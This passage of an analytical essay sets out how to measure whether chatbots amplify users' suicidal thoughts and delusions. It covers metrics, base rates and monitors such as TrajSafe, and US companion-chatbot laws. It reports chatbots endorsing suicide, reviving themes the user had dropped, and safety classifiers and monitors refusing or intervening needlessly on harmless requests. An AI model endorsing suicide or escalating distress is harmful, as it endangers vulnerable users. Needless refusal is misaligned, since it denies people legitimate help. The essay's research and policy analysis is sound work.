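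Long replies have more room for an endorsement, which could explain part of that difference, but not a rise over time if the replies stayed the same length. Suppose the chatbot endorsed suicide in three of its first ten replies on the subject and nine of its last ten. A company that tracked only mentions would rate this conversation as fairly safe. It would also rate a chatbot as dangerous for helping a user write a long safety plan, even if that chatbot never endorsed suicide.

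### Who brings the theme up

A chatbot that answers a question about suicide is in a different position from one that returns to the subject after the user has moved on. To separate them, researchers can count an introduction whenever someone mentions the theme for the first time, or for the first time after, say, five turns in which neither side mentioned it:

Introduction share = chatbot introductions ÷ all introductions

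In the invented conversation, the user brings up suicide at turns 3 and 13, and the chatbot brings it up at turns 22 and 31, so the chatbot's share is 50%. This measure captures persistence, since the theme might have ended at turn 16 if the chatbot had not revived it.

The result depends heavily on the length of the gap the rule requires. If the three gaps in this conversation are five turns long, a rule requiring six would count only the user's first mention, and the chatbot's share would fall to zero. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see the data and report the results under other rules too.

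A high share can also be a sign of good care. Suppose a user writes that she has given away her dog and can't see the point of making plans. A chatbot that recognises the hint and asks whether she is thinking about suicide is following the safety guidelines, but it is also the first to use the word. Whoever labels the conversation has to record that the user introduced the theme.

### Intensity and slope

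The next two measures need a score for every message. This table shows five turns from another invented conversation, with intensity scored from 0 to 10.

| Turn | User's message | Chatbot's reply | Intensity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The intensity gap is the score of a reply minus the score of the user's message before it. The average here is +1, so the chatbot tends to go a little further than the user. A conversation can still escalate when the average gap is zero. If the chatbot had matched each of the user's scores here, both sides would have climbed from 2 to 7.

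The slope measures that climb. It is the gradient of the straight line that best fits the scores:

Slope = Σ(t − average t)(s − average s) ÷ Σ(t − average t)²

Here t is the turn number, s is the score, and Σ means the sum over all turns. For the user's messages, the average turn number is 3 and the average score is 4. The numerator is 12 and the denominator is 10, so her intensity rises by 1.2 points per turn.

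A single slope does not show how scores rose and fell during a conversation. Scores of 2, 5, 8, 5 and 2 have a slope of zero, and so do five scores of 8, although the crisis passed in the first case and never eased in the second. The slope also includes any change that would have happened without the chatbot.

Both measures depend on the accuracy of the scores. The DelusionScore that Shimgekar and colleagues used was trained on posts labelled according to the forum they came from. They report that when two people read 100 of these posts, their judgements matched the forum labels for 80. A classifier can therefore reproduce such labels accurately and still be wrong about many messages.

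### Influence and half-life

The decay rates in the model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to real chat logs are easier to understand as half-lives. A half-life is the number of messages it takes for half of the influence to disappear. For a decay rate of λ:

Half-life = ln 2 ÷ λ, or about 0.69 ÷ λ

Mehta and colleagues estimate that the chatbot's influence on the user has a half-life of 0.81 messages and its influence on itself 2.52. They estimate that the user's influence on the chatbot has a half-life of 0.46 messages and her influence on herself 2.40. These half-lives measure how long endorsement persists. They need to be read alongside the strength of the influence, because a weak effect can last a long time.

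Because the influence of closely spaced endorsements adds up, Mehta and colleagues also measured how well the total influence at one message predicted the total at later messages. This link was detectable up to 17 messages later for the chatbot's influence on itself, nine for its influence on the user, and four for the user's influence on the chatbot.

The half-life here is measured in messages, so a reply after ten seconds counts the same as one after a night's sleep. The estimates come from hundreds of thousands of messages, and one user's 40-turn conversation would be far too short to give a reliable half-life.

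Researchers with less data can calculate how much more likely a problem is just after it has occurred:

Persistence lift = chance of the problem in the reply after one that had it ÷ its overall rate

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) calculates this for 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations from DelusionEval and finds that risk factors tend to recur in adjacent replies. They also cluster within a reply. When a reply contained one risk factor, others were 3.6 to 15.3 times as common as they were overall.

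Lift can be high even when no message influences another. Suppose one conversation in ten concerns a delusion, and each chatbot reply in those conversations independently has a 50% chance of endorsing it. The chatbot endorses no delusions in other conversations. The overall rate of endorsement is 5%, but the rate just after an endorsement is 50%, so the lift is 10. Comparing replies within the same conversation would remove most of this error.

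### Failures and recoveries

The number of turns to the first failure is the simplest measure of how long a safeguard lasts. It is the smallest t for which reply t breaks the rule under test. Conversations that never fail have no such t, so it is hard to decide how to count them.

Say that ten test conversations run for 20 turns each. One fails at turn 4, one fails at turn 6, and eight do not fail. Averaging only the failures gives 5 turns, which makes the chatbot look terrible. Counting the other eight as if they had failed at turn 20 gives 17, which is also wrong, because they might have lasted another 200 turns. It is better to report the share that have not yet failed at each turn, here 80% at turn 20, along with the failure rate among those still running:

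Failure rate at turn t = conversations that first fail at turn t ÷ conversations with no failure before turn t

If the rate of endorsement rises from turn to turn, the safeguard is weakening or the user is pressing harder. The number of turns to the first failure can show when endorsement first appears, but not whether it is growing.

What happens after the failure matters at least as much, because Mehta and colleagues expect some harmful replies to be inevitable among the billions of messages people send each week. One way to measure recovery is:

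Recovery rate = failures followed by three safe replies in a row ÷ all failures followed by at least three replies

A measure of failed recovery needs a benchmark. With the average strengths in Mehta's model and a user who endorses nothing, a chatbot that has just endorsed a delusion once would give its next three replies without another endorsement about 64% of the time, compared with 80% if it had not made the first endorsement. The gap is a better measure of failed recovery than the 64% alone.

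A chatbot can also seem to recover only because the user changed the subject. If she starts talking about dinner, three safe replies are weak evidence of recovery, so a test should keep her on the original subject. Many of the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues ended at the first failure, and a test like that would have to continue the conversation past that point to measure recovery.

### Choosing a comparison

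None of these numbers measures amplification on its own, because each leaves out what would have happened without the chatbot's contribution. Researchers have three main ways to estimate that.

The cleanest measure compares how the same conversation continues after the original reply and after a neutral one. At turn 22 of the invented conversation, the chatbot brings up suicide again. A researcher could continue from there 100 times with the original reply and 100 times with one that answers the user's latest question without mentioning suicide. If the user raises suicide in 30% of her later messages after the original reply and 18% after the neutral one, the original reply added 12 percentage points. This method requires a simulated user, because a real person can't go back to turn 22. With real people, a company would have to choose randomly between two acceptable replies during the conversation.

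Logs allow weaker comparisons, which work best in combination. Suppose a group of users raised a fear in 10% of their messages in January and 30% in March, after receiving a new version of the chatbot. Compared with their own earlier conversations, that is a rise of 20 points. But a matched group, with similar ages, subjects and January rates, kept the old version and went from 10% to 25%, a rise of 15 points. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the new version accounts for the remaining 5 points.

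That condition may not hold, because people who choose a new version may use chatbots more or be going through a difficult time. The company could solve this by assigning versions at random. Earlier conversations are also an imperfect baseline if the chatbot was already encouraging the fear in January, or if researchers chose people in crisis, who often improve anyway.

### Why most alerts can be false

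A measure that works well for research can still be poor at picking out individuals. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Imagine a detector with 95% sensitivity, meaning it finds 95% of these users, and 99% specificity, meaning it correctly passes over 99% of everyone else. In a million users:

- 1,500 show the signs, and the detector finds 1,425 of them.
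- 998,500 do not, and the detector wrongly flags 9,985 of them.
- It raises 11,410 alerts, of which 1,425, or about 12.5%, are right.

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of the people who show no signs, but seven in eight of its alerts are false. With 700 million weekly users, it would wrongly flag about 7 million people a week. For half of the alerts to be right, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.86%.

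Real detectors may also find fewer than 95% of cases. Ash's safety system found at most 85% of the conversations that mentioned suicide or self-injury, even if every conversation it detected was a real case.

Amplification is even harder to detect because it presumably occurs in only some of these conversations. If it affected one in ten of the users who show signs of suicidal planning, only 1.4% of the alerts from an equally accurate detector would be correct.

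Two alerts about the same user would be right 93% of the time if the detector's errors were independent, but they probably aren't. A novelist whose character is suicidal, for example, will probably set off the detector every time she works on the chapter. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of harm, and the clustering in the paper is a reason to expect repeated errors like these. Repeated detections are more informative about a conversation than a single one, but they are not independent evidence of a person's state of mind.

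How accurate an alert needs to be depends on what it triggers. It may be worth showing a crisis number to seven people who don't need it in order to reach one who does, but the same evidence would not justify calling the police.

### Hints, fiction and other languages

Counts and classifiers also make the fewest errors on plain statements in the language of their training data, but people in distress often avoid plain statements. In research cited by Peart and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another study they cite, the sign of danger was a cultural reference that a reader would have to recognise. GPT-5 mentioned the risk of suicide in 41.7% of its replies, and GPT-4o in 8.3%.

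Peart and colleagues describe an ethnography of a South Indian community in which women communicated distress largely through complaints about their bodies. A monitor that looked for sadness or hopelessness would miss their distress even if it were translated into their language. The transcripts that Mehta and colleagues used were all in English, so the half-lives they reported may not apply elsewhere.

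A measure of amplification needs to account for fictional framing without excluding all fiction. Mehta and colleagues warn that software may easily misread religious, figurative, fictional or joking statements as delusions. Yet some of the conversations they studied seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turn into real belief, and a measure that excluded fiction would miss them. A researcher can look for the point where the user starts to apply the story to her own life, such as when she asks whether she should warn her sister about the villain.

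Memory makes it unclear where a conversation begins and ends. If the chatbot raises a fear in the first reply of a new chat because of a note it stored months earlier, a measure that looks only at the new chat will record that the chatbot introduced the fear but miss where it came from. Properly measuring how long a theme persists means linking one person's conversations over months, including the notes the chatbot keeps.

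Tracking harmful themes through a whole conversation creates a detailed record of someone's mental health. Mehta and colleagues warn that such methods could be used to profile vulnerable users or keep them engaged at their weakest moments, and that automatic labels could lead to stigma or restricted accounts. They consider their own software unsuitable for diagnosis, screening or automatic enforcement. For systems that do act on individuals, they recommend human review and a way to contest decisions. A company that only wants to compare two versions of its chatbot can avoid much of the risk by keeping yes-or-no labels and deleting the names.

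### Monitors that follow a conversation

Some systems try to redirect a conversation as it happens. The best-documented is TrajSafe, which Guo and colleagues built to stop malicious users from obtaining harmful help one step at a time. It is a small language model that reads the conversation before each reply. It then either does nothing or privately instructs the chatbot to add a caution, ask what the user intends, limit the content, steer towards a safer goal or refuse.

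Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe by trying several interventions at the same point in a conversation and following each to see how the conversation turned out. A combined score gave equal weight to safe outcomes and well-judged interventions. In a harmless conversation, TrajSafe got full marks for judgment only if it never intervened. In a malicious one, it got full marks for intervening once or twice and lost marks for each further intervention.

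The test used 132 malicious scenarios and 146 harmless ones that looked sensitive. GPT-5-mini alone gave harmful help in 19 of the malicious scenarios and refused needlessly in 18 of the harmless ones. The table compares these results with those for two safeguards.

| GPT-5-mini with | Harmful help, of 132 | Needless refusals, of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 19 | 18 |
| A general safety classifier that checks each request | 8 | 78 |
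| TrajSafe | 1 | 22 |

The classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, also received the whole conversation, so reading the history does not by itself prevent false alarms. Guo and colleagues' training seems to be why TrajSafe raised fewer. TrajSafe intervened in 5% of turns in the harmless scenarios, or about twice in a 40-turn conversation, though often mildly. It also intervened on about one in eight questions from a standard test of general knowledge. For example, it mistook the patient in a medical exam question for a real one and advised seeing a specialist. In a separate timing test with a smaller model, TrajSafe lengthened the average turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds.

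TrajSafe has not been shown to work for distress, and its training might be counterproductive there. A suicidal user has no malicious goal, so the conversation would count as harmless and the scoring would reward TrajSafe for not intervening. TrajSafe often responds to malicious users by steering the conversation towards another goal. In conversations about mental health, that would often mean changing the subject, which OpenAI's guidance forbids. A monitor for amplification would need a different target, such as lowering the chatbot's endorsement rate without making it discuss the user's feelings less often.

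*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) evaluates a system closer to that purpose. Its annotators judge the risk at each turn in light of the conversation so far. If they find any, they also rate whether the chatbot's response was proportionate and whether it damaged rapport with the user. The rapport rating records a harm that a count of needless refusals misses, because a chatbot can keep answering while making someone feel like a case to be managed.

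Companies have begun to deploy safeguards that take earlier context into account, such as OpenAI's safety summaries of earlier warning signs. OpenAI's published results do not show how often a summary is wrong. The summaries track the user's risk, but detecting amplification would also require tracking the chatbot's contribution.

### What the law requires companies to detect and report

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that this may include general-purpose chatbots. Companies must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicidal content and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also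 report each year how many referrals they issued and describe their protocols.

Referrals can rise because the chatbot gained users, detection improved, more users were in distress, or the chatbot made users worse. In the invented conversation, a company could report up to 20 referrals without reporting the 12 endorsements in the same replies.

An earlier version of the bill came closer to measuring amplification. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), it would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot "brought up suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Together, these counts would have given a rough version of the introduction share, although the second would have included questions asked out of concern. The bill also required independent audits. A later analysis, the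 California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), records that trade groups including TechNet objected that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without significantly reducing risk. The final law omits both counts and the audits.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Peart and colleagues point out that the laws in both states don't cover distress that emerges indirectly and gradually.

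By September 2026, 12 states had passed companion-chatbot laws, most of which take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 require detection and referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's plan must use clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does if someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. To comply, a company has to track the user across more than one message, which is a step towards measuring the trajectory of a conversation. But the figure that Oregon and Washington require companies to publish each year is the number of referrals.

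California's SB 1119, one of two newer laws that protect minors, requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. With the detector described above, seven of every eight alerts would be false if 0.15% of young users were at risk, and about half would be false if 1% were. The law also requires a yearly risk assessment and an independent audit, but the audit reports are confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). An auditor could find amplification without the public learning of it.

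The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes furthest in addressing the causes of amplification. For users a company knows to be minors, it bans flattery and sycophancy, content that endorses suicide, and encouragement to keep secrets or avoid professional help. It also bans using health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The ban on older information would stop a chatbot from reviving an old fear, but a literal reading could also rule out safety summaries.

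A ban on unprompted questions about the user's emotions has a similar drawback, because it could discourage a chatbot from asking about the hints that Peart and colleagues tested. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not require them to report how often their chatbots do any of these things.

To reveal amplification, a company would have to randomly sample conversations in which a theme appears and publish the introduction share and the early and late endorsement rates for each version of its chatbot. It would also need results for similar users it had randomly assigned to another version. All of these figures would be totals without names, so they would comply with SB 243's ban on identifying users. But the law limits the yearly report to the items it lists, so the company would have to publish the figures separately.
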